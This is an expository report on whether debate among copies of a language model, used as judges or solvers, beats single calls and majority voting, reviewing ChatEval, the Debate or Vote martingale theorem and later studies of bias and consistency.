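# Whether debate between AI judges can exceed the capability of the underlying model

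## What it would mean for a debate to exceed its model

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a large language model consider the same question and read one another's arguments, and a vote or a judge then decides the answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes two purposes. In debate for answer generation, the models revise their answers to try to reach a better joint result. In debate for oversight, a judge uses the competing arguments to assess answers that it might be unable to produce or check on its own.

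A language-model judge is a model that receives a question, one or more answers to it and some criteria, and returns a score or a verdict. It may score one answer at a time (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) explains that developers turned to such judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, track human opinion poorly on open-ended questions. A single judge also has faults, including a preference for long answers and for phrasing that resembles its own. Letting several judges argue before they decide is one attempt to correct these faults. The question such a panel debates is whether an answer is good, so most of what follows applies equally to judging an answer and to solving a problem.

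Whether a debate can exceed its model depends on what should count as the model's own performance. The language model whose instances play the roles in a debate is called the *backbone*. Agents that all run on the same backbone form a *homogeneous panel*, even if their prompts give them different roles. Everything such a panel writes is output from the backbone, so in that sense the panel can never exceed it. But one call rarely elicits everything a model can produce, so a panel may still exceed the backbone's performance on a single call.

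### Why copies of one model disagree

A language model computes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time rather than looking up a stored answer. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs give much the same text. Usually, though, the procedure draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and other settings exclude the least probable tokens. One different token early on can change all the reasoning that follows.

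Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, describes a reasoning model as "a distribution over possible attempts". The formal model in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) treats a homogeneous panel the same way. The agents share all their parameters, and their first answers differ only because of random sampling.

The simplest way to use this variety is a *majority vote*, also called self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, which samples several chains of reasoning independently and takes the most frequent final answer, ignoring the reasoning behind it. The hope is that different correct chains reach the same answer more often than wrong ones do. Because the samples never interact, the vote is a natural contrast to debate.

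### The two formats, on one puzzle

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the format this report calls *round-robin debate* and illustrates it with a school puzzle. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? (The answer is 595, since there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds.) With two agents, the debate runs as follows.

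1. Each agent answers alone. One sets up a muddled equation, tries out values, settles on 40 rubies and answers 225. The other works straight through and answers 595.
2. The program copies each agent's solution into the other's prompt and asks for an updated response. The agent with 225 now accepts that there are 140 rubies, but wrongly takes 35 off the emeralds and answers 560. The other stays at 595.
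3. The program repeats the exchange, and both agents answer 595.
4. A vote or some other fixed rule turns the last answers into the result.

Debate has many variants. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), for instance, splits a logic puzzle into parts and gives every agent a separate chance to revise after the arguments about each part, before the final vote.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced *judged debate*. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a separate judge reads the exchange and names the winner. One debater's win is the other's loss. The paper envisioned a human judge, but a language model can also fill the role. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the experimenters assign the two answers, and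 both debaters see the earlier rounds and write at the same time in each new one.

In this format, one debater has to defend 225 as the answer to the gem puzzle, and the other has to defend 595. The second debater points out that 225 assumes 40 rubies, and that 40 is not 35 fewer than 175. The judge can settle that point with one subtraction, without having solved the puzzle. The debaters don't have to agree, and neither has a vote.

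### Two reasons why a debate might help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects this gap with two older distinctions, the one psychologists draw between recalling a thing and recognising it, and the one computer scientists draw between finding a solution and checking one. The second is the subject of the P versus NP problem, which is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Khan and colleagues say that all proposals to have weaker models supervise stronger ones share the basic assumption that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

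Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that this depends on how many correct answers a question has. If there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two. If there are many, producing one may be easier than checking one. For example, it is easy to draw two networks that differ, by giving one an extra link, but it can be hard to decide whether two arbitrary large networks are the same apart from their labels. A judge who only has to choose between two answers has an easier task than one who checks a single answer, though guessing would be right half the time.

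Debate is meant to make the judge's work even easier. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters arguing about where to go on holiday, one for Alaska and the other for Bali. A judge who could not have listed the world's best destinations can still compare two, and picks Bali. The first debater objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. Each statement supplies a fact that the judge had overlooked, and the judge follows one line of argument instead of weighing every consideration. The scheme depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they leave for experiments to test.

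The other reason has nothing to do with argument. A debate spends more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how much more. If K agents each write T times, counting the initial answer, they make K × T calls, and from the second round on each agent must also read what the K − 1 others wrote. In tokens, the whole run costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the share of one sample's tokens that belongs to the answer and not to the prompt. Three agents that answer and revise once make six calls. If prompt and answer are equally long, r is one half and the debate costs as much as nine samples. Five agents over three rounds cost as much as 35. More samples or longer reasoning can raise a model's accuracy with no exchange between agents at all, so a debate that beats one call may owe its gain to the arguments or just to the larger budget.

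### Five things to compare a debate with

Suppose, with invented scores, that one call to the backbone model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a majority vote 65, and a debate 70. At least one agent's initial answer is correct on 80 of the questions. A larger model gets 75 right in one call. If the debate has a judge, the judge is a smaller model that gets 55 right on its own.

| The debate's 70 compared with | Right out of 100 | Verdict on the debate |
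|---|---|---|
| One call of the backbone | 60 | 10 ahead |
| Majority vote at matched compute | 65 | 5 ahead |
| Coverage of the initial answers | 80 | 10 behind |
| One larger model | 75 | 5 behind |
| The judge deciding alone | 55 | 15 ahead |

The 60 is the backbone's *single-call accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly when asked once. It is the easiest baseline to beat and the least informative, because the debate had more samples and tokens as well as an exchange of arguments.

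A vote at *matched compute*, where both methods may use the same number of calls or tokens, removes most of that advantage. Exact equality is hard to arrange, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a sensible rule for when it fails. Crediting the debate with a gain requires comparing it with a vote that had at least as large a budget, while denying the gain requires only a vote with no more than the debate's budget. If the 65 in the table came from three samples and the debate used as much compute as nine, the five-point lead would be little evidence of a gain from debate.

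*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one initial answer is correct. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call this event a "proposal hit" and stress that nobody can use it to answer questions, since identifying a hit requires knowing the right answer. Coverage measures what a perfect *readout* would achieve, where the readout is the step that turns the proposed answers and arguments into one final answer. A plain vote over the initial answers cannot exceed coverage, but a debate can, because agents may come up with new answers after reading each other's. Coverage grows with the number of agents, so a coverage figure means little without that number.

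For someone with a budget, the relevant comparison is with a larger model, since they can run many copies of a small model or call a big one once. This comparison is also relevant to whether a better backbone raises the limit. Suppose the old backbone gets 60 right in one call and 70 in a debate among its copies, while a new backbone gets 70 in one call and 75 in a debate. The new debate scores higher than the old one, but debate now adds only five points over a single call, down from ten.

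Judged debate needs its own baseline, which is the same judge answering the same questions without reading a debate. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call it direct question answering. A judge can beat this baseline by 15 points and still do worse than the debaters would have done if asked directly. If the debaters have read a text that the judge has not, part of the gain may also come from the judge simply learning facts from that text. Both papers also include *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer to the judge without an opponent. Beating consultancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, as Kenton and colleagues concede, and so a judge may do worse with a consultant than without one.

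### Reasoning the model "cannot otherwise express"

A bolder claim is that debate brings out reasoning the backbone cannot otherwise express. That could mean several things, which the 100 questions help distinguish. If a vote over the agents' initial answers also gets 65 right, then there are 15 questions that the vote missed but some agent answered correctly (this share is the *recoverable headroom*), and 20 that no agent answered correctly. The debate might reach 70 by keeping all 65 and correcting five of the 15. The same total would have a different explanation if the debate corrected nine of the 15, found the answers to two of the 20, and got six wrong that the vote had right.

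On the weakest reading, a debate exceeds its model when it recovers correct reasoning that the model produced but a majority vote rejected. For example, one agent in five solves the problem and the other four share a mistake. A debate that recovers the correct answer has improved how the final answer is chosen from the model's outputs. That is useful, but a good checker might have done the same without a debate.

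A more interesting possibility is that the correct answer appears only after an agent has read another agent's argument. Du and colleagues give examples in which every agent starts out wrong and the group ends up right. It is hard to show that the argument caused the correction, because a model may change its answer merely because someone asks again. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) therefore includes a self-reflection control, in which an agent reconsiders its initial answer alone, and compares this with conditions in which the agent starts from the same answer but sees its peers' conclusions, with or without their reasoning. A new answer is also not necessarily a better one, as with the 560 in the gem puzzle, which neither agent had proposed before.

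In the strongest sense, a debate exceeds its model when it reaches an answer that no amount of sampling from the model would have produced. Five wrong first attempts are poor evidence of that. If a model solves a question in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 2%, five attempts contain a correct one about a tenth of the time, and 256 attempts do so more than 99% of the time. Zhou counts a question as "out of reach" if the chance of even one success in 256 attempts is 40% or less, which means no more than about one correct attempt in 500. This cut-off is a convention, but some convention is unavoidable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would hit on a correct solution given an astronomical number of samples. They add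 that a wrong chain of reasoning sometimes ends in the right number, so for mathematics they read some of the solutions by hand.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a homogeneous panel could exceed its underlying model by pooling knowledge. If all its agents see the same prompt, their messages depend only on that prompt, the shared parameters and chance. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this argument using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages computed from C. Then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), which means that the messages carry no more information about the answer than the context does. But the theorem assumes a reader who makes perfect use of the context. Language models overlook things in long prompts,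 so a message that restates the relevant part may help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi similarly argues that debate with a shared prompt cannot add information but does add computation, which can help a limited model.

Debaters that are stronger or better informed than the judge can show it an answer that it would not have reached in any number of its own attempts, although it still has to recognise that the answer is right.

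## ChatEval and later panels of debating judges

Researchers who need ratings of text usually hire several annotators, because one person's view can be biased or erratic. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to language-model judges, and it is usually cited for the claim that a panel of debating judges does better than a single judge.

### How ChatEval works

ChatEval uses a round-robin debate between agents to judge the quality of a text or compare two answers. All the agents in a panel run on the same model, either ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) or GPT-4. The temperature is 0, so random sampling makes little difference between them. Instead, each agent's prompt contains a different short persona, such as a critic who should question the others' judgments, a scientist, or a member of the general public.

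1. The program shows the first agent the question and both answers, and asks it to consider their helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The agent explains its view and scores each answer from 1 to 10.
2. The next agent receives the same material along with the first agent's message, and responds. The agents speak in a fixed order, and when all have spoken they go round again.
3. The program takes a majority vote. If the task is to rate one text and not to compare two, it averages the agents' scores.

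The agents don't have to reach a consensus. In one example, three of them compare two lists of ways to cope with stress. The first prefers the more detailed list. The second agrees but adds that a concise list has merits too, and the third finds the two equally good. After further discussion the panel returns a tie, which was also the human verdict.

Chan and colleagues tested the system on two tasks. In the first, the judge decided whether ChatGPT or Vicuna-13B, an early open chatbot, had given the better answer to each of 80 open-ended questions. In the second, the judge rated 360 replies from 60 conversations for qualities such as coherence and naturalness. Both tests measured agreement with human raters.

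With two agents speaking twice each, debate raised accuracy on the 80 questions from 53.8% to 60.0% with ChatGPT (five more correct) and from 61.3% to 63.8% with GPT-4 (two more). On the conversations, the correlation with human scores rose from 0.544 to 0.552 with ChatGPT and from 0.658 to 0.684 with GPT-4. On both tasks, the ChatGPT panel did worse than the GPT-4 panel and also worse than a single GPT-4 judge.

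Yu credits ChatEval with improving correlation by roughly 10–16% over single-agent prompting, but those percentages come from a comparison with G-Eval, an earlier single-judge method with its own prompt. G-Eval reached a correlation of 0.588 using GPT-4, while a single GPT-4 judge with ChatEval's prompt reached 0.658 without any debate. Debate added only 0.026 to that, or about 4%.

### A larger budget for the single judge

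Two agents that each speak twice make four model calls, while the single judge makes one. In the conference version of the paper, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a baseline that narrows this gap. The same model judges each pair several times under different personas, without any discussion between them, and the program averages the results.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) supply a closer match in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. Three of them had labelled the 80 pairs by hand, and they found that the judges' verdicts depended heavily on which answer came first. When they swapped the two answers, ChatGPT's verdicts conflicted on 66 of the 80 pairs and GPT-4's on 37. Their remedy is to have the judge write its reasons before its scores, three times for each order of the answers, and to average the six results, without any debate.

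| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 53.7% | 60.8% |
| Several personas, averaged, no debate | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Six samples over both orders, no debate | 58.7% | 62.5% |
| ChatEval debate | 60.0% | 63.8% |

(The ChatEval rows are averages over five runs, so they differ slightly from the 2023 figures.)

Debate scores 1.3 points higher than the six samples with either model, a difference of about one question in 80. ChatEval also corrects for the order of the answers, and if it does so by holding each debate in both orders, it makes eight calls where the sampling method makes six. The two methods also use different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Still, the six samples achieve most of the gain over one judge without any exchange of arguments, and 80 questions are too few to establish that debate adds the rest. At an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from the choice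 of questions alone is about 5.5 points, although testing both methods on the same questions cancels some of that error in the comparison.

Debate's lead over the averaged personas is larger, at 4.5 points for ChatGPT and 2.3 for GPT-4, and is the paper's best evidence that the exchange itself matters. But on kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, ChatGPT scored 0.30 with debate and 0.29 with averaged personas.

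The human labels are uncertain too. The three annotators matched the majority verdict only 71.7% of the time on average, even though each had a vote in it. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with one pooled label often makes the judge appear to match or surpass people.

### What the personas contribute

Chan and colleagues also gave both ChatGPT agents the same persona, a plain "Annotator". Accuracy fell to 53.8%, the same as the single judge's score, which is unsurprising at temperature 0. Giving the agents different personas helped a little without discussion and more with it. Extra rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement.

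Personas add no evidence, but debate can still shift the agents' threshold for choosing one verdict over another, as Ji (2026) observes in *More Debate, Same Evidence*.

Later systems gave the judges more elaborate roles. Yu describes DEBATE, in which a devil's advocate attacks a first score, and CourtEval, in which a prosecutor and a defender argue before a grader revises its score. MAJ-EVAL derives its personas from documents in the relevant field, so a medical summary might get a panel of doctors, patients and caregivers. All three reportedly agreed with people more closely than single-model methods did. Independent retests of debating judges have been much less favourable.

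### Debate makes verdicts less consistent

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested judges without human labels by checking whether their verdicts were consistent with each other. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order. *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict. A second measure is the fewest verdicts that would have to change for the six answers to form a consistent ranking. If a correct ranking exists, the judge must have made at least that many errors.

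Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while one model wrote all six answers in the hard set. Feng and colleagues ran ChatEval on two Qwen3 models with three personas (critic, psychologist and scientist). They also tested panels of three different models that pooled their verdicts without debating, and compared each of these panels with its best member. The table shows instability before and after the change, so lower is better.

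| Change | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: one judge → debate | 0.129 → 0.334 | 0.386 → 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B: one judge → debate | 0.180 → 0.261 | 0.649 → 0.518 |
| Three stronger models: best member → panel | 0.072 → 0.067 | 0.250 → 0.245 |
| Three weaker models: best member → panel | 0.133 → 0.116 | 0.415 → 0.400 |

Debate worsened results in three of the four comparisons. The exception, Qwen3-30B on the hard set, is doubtful because the paper's main results give the same model working alone an instability of 0.413 on that set, not 0.649. With 0.413 as the baseline, debate would be worse here too. Feng and colleagues tried to improve the method by cutting the debate to one round, swapping a persona and letting the agents speak simultaneously, but every variant did worse than no debate.

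The panels of different models improved only slightly on their best members. The weaker panel remained far behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best member of the stronger panel, which scored 0.072 and 0.250 alone. Using a better judge helped more than adding other models to a worse one. The experiment does not separate the effect of debate from that of diversity, since the panels differ from ChatEval in both and also use other models.

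Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent but often wrong. Across 13 single judges, instability had a correlation of 0.89 with errors on a labelled benchmark, but Feng and colleagues did not establish that link for debates.

### Strict and lenient judges

*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement with people directly. Six models, from Gemma 3 4B to Qwen3.5-27B and including GPT-4o-mini, scored 600 Korean school-style essays and 700 news summaries on several criteria from 1 to 5. The debate paired an agent instructed to be strict with one instructed to be lenient. Both scored the text, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own, four times over. The result was the average of their final scores.

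The experimenters ran three ablations, each changing one part of the system, to separate the possible causes of any difference. One used the strict judge alone, to measure the effect of the role without an exchange. Another kept the exchange but gave both agents neutral instructions. The last kept the strict and lenient roles but hid each agent's scores from the other, to test whether an agent moves its own score towards one it sees. The table shows the root-mean-square error against human ratings, in points on the scale, and the mean score.

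| Judge | Essays: error | Essays: mean | Summaries: error | Summaries: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | – | 3.49 | – | 4.29 |
| One neutral judge | 0.644 | 3.35 | 0.682 | 3.94 |
| Strict–lenient debate | 0.935 | 2.90 | 0.813 | 3.83 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.973 | 2.73 | 0.884 | 3.67 |
| Neutral debate | 0.733 | 3.25 | 0.687 | 3.96 |
| Debate with hidden scores | 1.040 | 2.77 | 0.994 | 3.67 |

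In this comparison, the single judge's ratings were the closest to those given by people, and its ranking of the texts was also the closest to theirs. It used one call, compared with ten for the debate.

Most of the damage came from the strict role. The strict and lenient agents did not cancel out, because the lenient prompt barely raised scores and the strict agent prevailed in the discussion. On the essays, the strict judge alone scored 0.75 points below the human mean, and the lenient judge alone scored 0.09 above it. Averaging the two would give a shortfall of about 0.33, but the shortfall after debate was 0.59. Hiding the scores did not help, so the bad answer was not simply due to the agents seeing the numbers.

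This seems to conflict with ChatEval, where different personas were essential. The tasks may partly explain the difference. If a strict persona lowers both scores in a comparison equally, the winner stays the same, but the change matters when the judge must match a human rating. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the strict–lenient debate also ranked the texts less well.

There were exceptions. A lenient judge alone had a smaller error than the neutral one on both tasks, though it ranked the texts worse. Song and colleagues suspect its error was smaller because the human raters were generous. With Qwen3.5-27B, the neutral debate beat the single judge on both tasks, in error and in ranking. The neutral debate gave mixed results for the other models, so there is no clear sign that debate starts to help once the backbone is large enough.

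### Agreement among agents and agreement with people

The same experiment shows that agreement between a panel's agents is little evidence of accuracy unless something else indicates where they have converged. Qwen3.5-27B's two agents ended the essay debates only 0.002 points apart on average, but their mean score had fallen from 2.76 to 2.32, further from the human mean of 3.49, and their error was the largest of any model's. Gemma 3 4B's agents stayed more than half a point apart throughout, yet their error (0.600) was almost the same as that of the model's single judge (0.599). Gemma 3 27B's agents converged and also stayed close to the human ratings.

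Noisy human ratings cannot explain all of debate's failures. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well models of up to 14 billion parameters, given a reference answer, could judge whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions were correct. Three agents criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and a majority vote settled any remaining disagreement. Debate lowered accuracy in every configuration tested. A plain vote among three different models was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, which was right 89.55% of the time.

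### Which biases debate enlarges

Debate may also make a judge worse by magnifying its existing biases. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a two-agent version of ChatEval. Over three rounds, a judge compares two answers, a critic challenges its verdict, and the judge reconsiders. The prompt encourages the critic to disagree.

They measured four biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict and counting how often the verdict stayed the same:

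- *Position bias*: they swapped the order of the answers.
- *Verbosity bias*: they made one answer longer without meaningfully improving it.
- *Bandwagon bias*: they added a statement that most people preferred one of the answers.
- *Chain-of-thought bias*: they asked the judge to work through the task itself before assessing the answers.

Consistency fell after the first round of debate on all four measures, in all nine pairings of judge and critic and on both datasets. When DeepSeek-V3, the largest model in the study, debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers were swapped fell from 82% to 72%. The share fell from 88% to 76% for chain-of-thought bias, but only from 75% to 72% for bandwagon bias. Two more rounds seldom restored the lost consistency.

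If debate made verdicts vary more from one run to the next, it would lower all four measures even without strengthening a preference for, say, longer answers. Either way, the verdict depends more on things that should not matter.

Ma and colleagues compared debate with a *meta-judge*, a model that reads independent verdicts from several different models and selects one or writes its own. The meta-judge's overall consistency stayed within about two percentage points of a single judge's. It often showed less position bias when it read four models' verdicts. For example, GPT-4o-mini's consistency on one dataset rose from 79% to 85%. Reading other models' verdicts is therefore not harmful in itself.

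The critic's bias also matters. When the critic was a model modified so that the order of the answers could not affect it, GPT-4o-mini's resistance to position bias rose with each round, from 79% before the debate to 83% after the third round on one dataset. Its resistance had fallen to 65% when the critic was a copy of itself. A copy tends to share the judge's position bias, which the modified critic lacked.

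## Debate compared with a plain majority vote

When a debate beats one judge, the gain may come from the exchange of arguments or from having several answers to count. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the two by comparing debates in which all agents revise their answers at the same time with a majority vote over the agents' initial answers. The vote did about as well as the debates or better in most tests, and the paper proves a theorem that offers an explanation.

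### When a vote beats a single call

A majority vote over independent answers makes the option a model already favours more likely to win, whether or not that option is right. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the right one with probability 0.6. Three independent answers are all right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With five answers, this rises to 68.3%. If the model picks the right option with probability 0.4, the majority is right 35.2% of the time with three answers and 31.7% with five.

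Majority voting can lower a benchmark score even when the model's average accuracy is above one half, because the calculations apply to each question separately. If a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, its single-call accuracy is 60%. A vote of three gets 97.2% of the first half and 21.6% of the second, which averages 59.4%.

With more than two options, the right answer doesn't need half the probability, only more than any other. Choi and colleagues' first theorem covers this case. Let K be the number of options, N the number of agents, and Δ the margin, meaning the probability of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², then

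P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

As the panel grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, however small the margin. But the theorem gives no guarantee for panels of a realistic size. With two options and a margin of 0.2, as in the first example, it requires more than 50 agents, and at 100 agents it guarantees only that the vote is right at least 16% of the time. A second version holds for any N as long as each agent is right with probability p above one half, and gives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²). For five agents at 0.6, that bound is 9.5%, while the true figure is 68.3%. The bounds show the direction of voting's effect on accuracy but give little information about its size.

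### Why debate leaves the expected belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues analyse debate by replacing each agent with a simple statistical model. An agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one per option, that works like a tally of votes.

1. Each agent draws a set of probabilities for the options from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over such sets, with the tally as its parameters. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of each answer is its share of the tally, so an agent with a tally of 3 for the right option and 2 for the wrong one is right with probability 3/5.
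2. Each agent reads the answers of its neighbours, a group that includes itself.
3. It adds one to its tally for every answer it reads. This is the correct Bayesian update for an agent that treats the answers as independent draws from the probabilities it is trying to learn.
4. It answers again from the new tally.

If the agent with the tally (3, 2) reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6, then on average three are right. Its expected new belief in the right option is therefore (3 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.6, the same as before. A single debate can still change the belief a lot, to 0.8 if all five answers are right or 0.3 if all five are wrong, but over many debates these changes average out to zero.

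To prove this in general, let p be the belief in the right option, S the total of the tally and n the number of answers read. The tally for the right option is pS, the expected number of right answers is np, and the new total is S + n, so the expected new belief is (pS + np)/(S + n) = p. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, a *martingale*.

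The proof requires the neighbours' average belief to equal the agent's own. If the neighbours averaged 0.8, the expected new belief of the agent in the example would be (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7. In a homogeneous panel where everyone reads everyone, the condition always holds, because the agents start with the same tally and add the same counts. It can fail if agents read only some of their peers' answers. With three agents in a row, the middle one reads three answers and the outer ones read two each, so their tallies differ after one round.

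Choi and colleagues conclude that the majority vote "does essentially all the work". Their theorem is about one agent's belief, however, while the output of a debate is a vote, and in this model debate can make the vote slightly worse. Five agents with the tally (3, 2) who vote immediately are right 68.3% of the time. If they read one another's answers once and then answer again, each is still right 60% of the time, but their vote is right only 66.7% of the time. They now share one updated tally, so they are more likely to be wrong together, and a vote can only correct errors that the others don't share. Debate therefore weakens the amplification that voting provides, which helps on a question where each agent is right only 40% of the time, raising the vote's accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%.

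### Debate and vote on seven benchmarks

In the main experiment, five agents ran on either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, at temperature 1. The seven benchmarks, each with 100 to 300 questions, covered arithmetic, school word problems (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), common sense, and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies (HH-RLHF). Choi and colleagues tried three arrangements: every agent read all the others, every agent read only some of the others, or a central agent combined the answers. They ran each arrangement for two, three and five rounds after the initial answers, giving nine debate setups per model.

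| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 72.05% | 62.03% |
| Best of the nine debates | 73.77% | 69.90% |
| Majority vote | 76.91% | 72.42% |

The comparison gives debate two advantages. It uses the best of nine debates, chosen after the results were known. Debate also uses more model calls, since even a two-round debate among five agents makes 15, while the vote makes five.

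For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes from a single benchmark. On 100 arithmetic problems of the form a + b × c + d − e ÷ f, the vote got 99% right, a single call 81%, and the best debate on average 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two points without the arithmetic. Debate therefore seems to have matched the vote on most material while using three times as many calls, and to have done much worse on arithmetic with Qwen.

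On HH-RLHF, the benchmark closest to a judge's work, both methods scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it is little help in comparing them. The vote agreed with the human preference on 48.7% of pairs with Qwen and 49.7% with Llama, and the debates ranged from 44% to 54%.

With a better underlying model, both methods scored higher, but their scores remained close. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate 94.0%, and both scored 86.7% on HellaSwag. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the benchmarks, the vote and the best debate were never more than about one point apart. Debate did slightly better than the vote when Qwen2.5-7B agents took on different professions for the medical questions, at 84.2% against 82.4%, but the difference was only five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, the vote beat every debate between agents with different professions by more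 than four points.

The software that extracts each agent's final answer may partly explain why earlier work found that debate beat voting. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K using the extraction rules of Du and colleagues, and got 66.2% for one call, 67.0% for the vote and 75.3% for a two-round debate. When they told every agent to state its final answer in a fixed format, the figures became 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%, which put the vote ahead of debate. The earlier rules had marked many correct answers wrong.

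### How well the theorem fits the measurements

If belief is a martingale, the average accuracy of individual agents should stay level from round to round. Choi and colleagues report curves that are "essentially flat", which is true of many but not all of them. Between the first and fifth rounds, the average accuracy of Qwen's agents went from 79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic.

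The curves also start after the first exchange, and the biggest change seems to come before that point. Qwen got 81.4% of the arithmetic right in a single call, but its agents averaged 54.0% after one round of debate. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. A neutral process would not lower accuracy like this, so reading other agents' work apparently did harm in mathematics, although some of the loss could again come from unreadable answers.

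A more direct test held the state of a debate fixed, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy before. The two differed by at most 2.4 points across three rounds of formal logic with each model. Agents in this debate read only some of their peers' responses, so the theorem's condition isn't guaranteed to hold. The approximation therefore seems to hold under some departures from the theorem's assumptions.

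The theorem also assumes a finite list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no such list and that a continuous quality score doesn't update by counting, so debate could improve creative writing. Choi and colleagues tested debate on summarising news articles, and the best agent's score barely moved over three rounds, but they used only 30 articles and a measure based on shared words. A judge that picks one of two answers or gives a score from 1 to 5 does choose from a finite list.

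### If correct answers could not be lost

Even when average accuracy doesn't change, some agents correct themselves and others abandon a right answer. To see what debate could achieve if agents never abandoned a right answer, Choi and colleagues built an oracle variant. It locks in an agent's answer for all later rounds as soon as that answer is correct, while the other agents go on revising.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the best oracle debate averaged 83.6%, nearly seven points above the vote. It beat the vote on every benchmark except arithmetic, where it scored 94% and the vote scored 99%. Nobody can use this method in practice, because it requires the answer key. It also isn't clean evidence that the arguments help, because each round gives every wrong agent another attempt and preserves every right answer, so the score would rise even if the agents ignored one another. The result shows how much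 accuracy could be gained by recognising correct answers when they appear.

Two practical variants used the majority answer as a substitute for the answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopts that majority answer with 30% probability. In two-round debates where all agents read each other's answers, both variants raised average accuracy from 73.3% to about 76.3%, still just below the 76.9% achieved by a majority vote without debate.

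### Agents that weigh reasons

One objection is that a language model reads arguments as well as counting answers, so a good argument from one peer might outweigh four bare assertions. If agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, right answers will carry more weight than wrong ones, and the expected belief in the right answer will rise.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, tested what agents respond to, using Choi and colleagues' protocol with three agents and three open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters. They showed an agent a disagreeing peer's full message, only its final answer, or only its reasoning, and measured how far each version moved the agent towards the peer's answer. The reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence with Qwen3.5-9B and 60% with Gemma-4-E4B, though the split is imprecise because reasoning often reveals the answer.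 A text also had much more influence when the prompt labelled it as the agent's own earlier opinion. Both results contradict a model in which every answer adds one to a tally.

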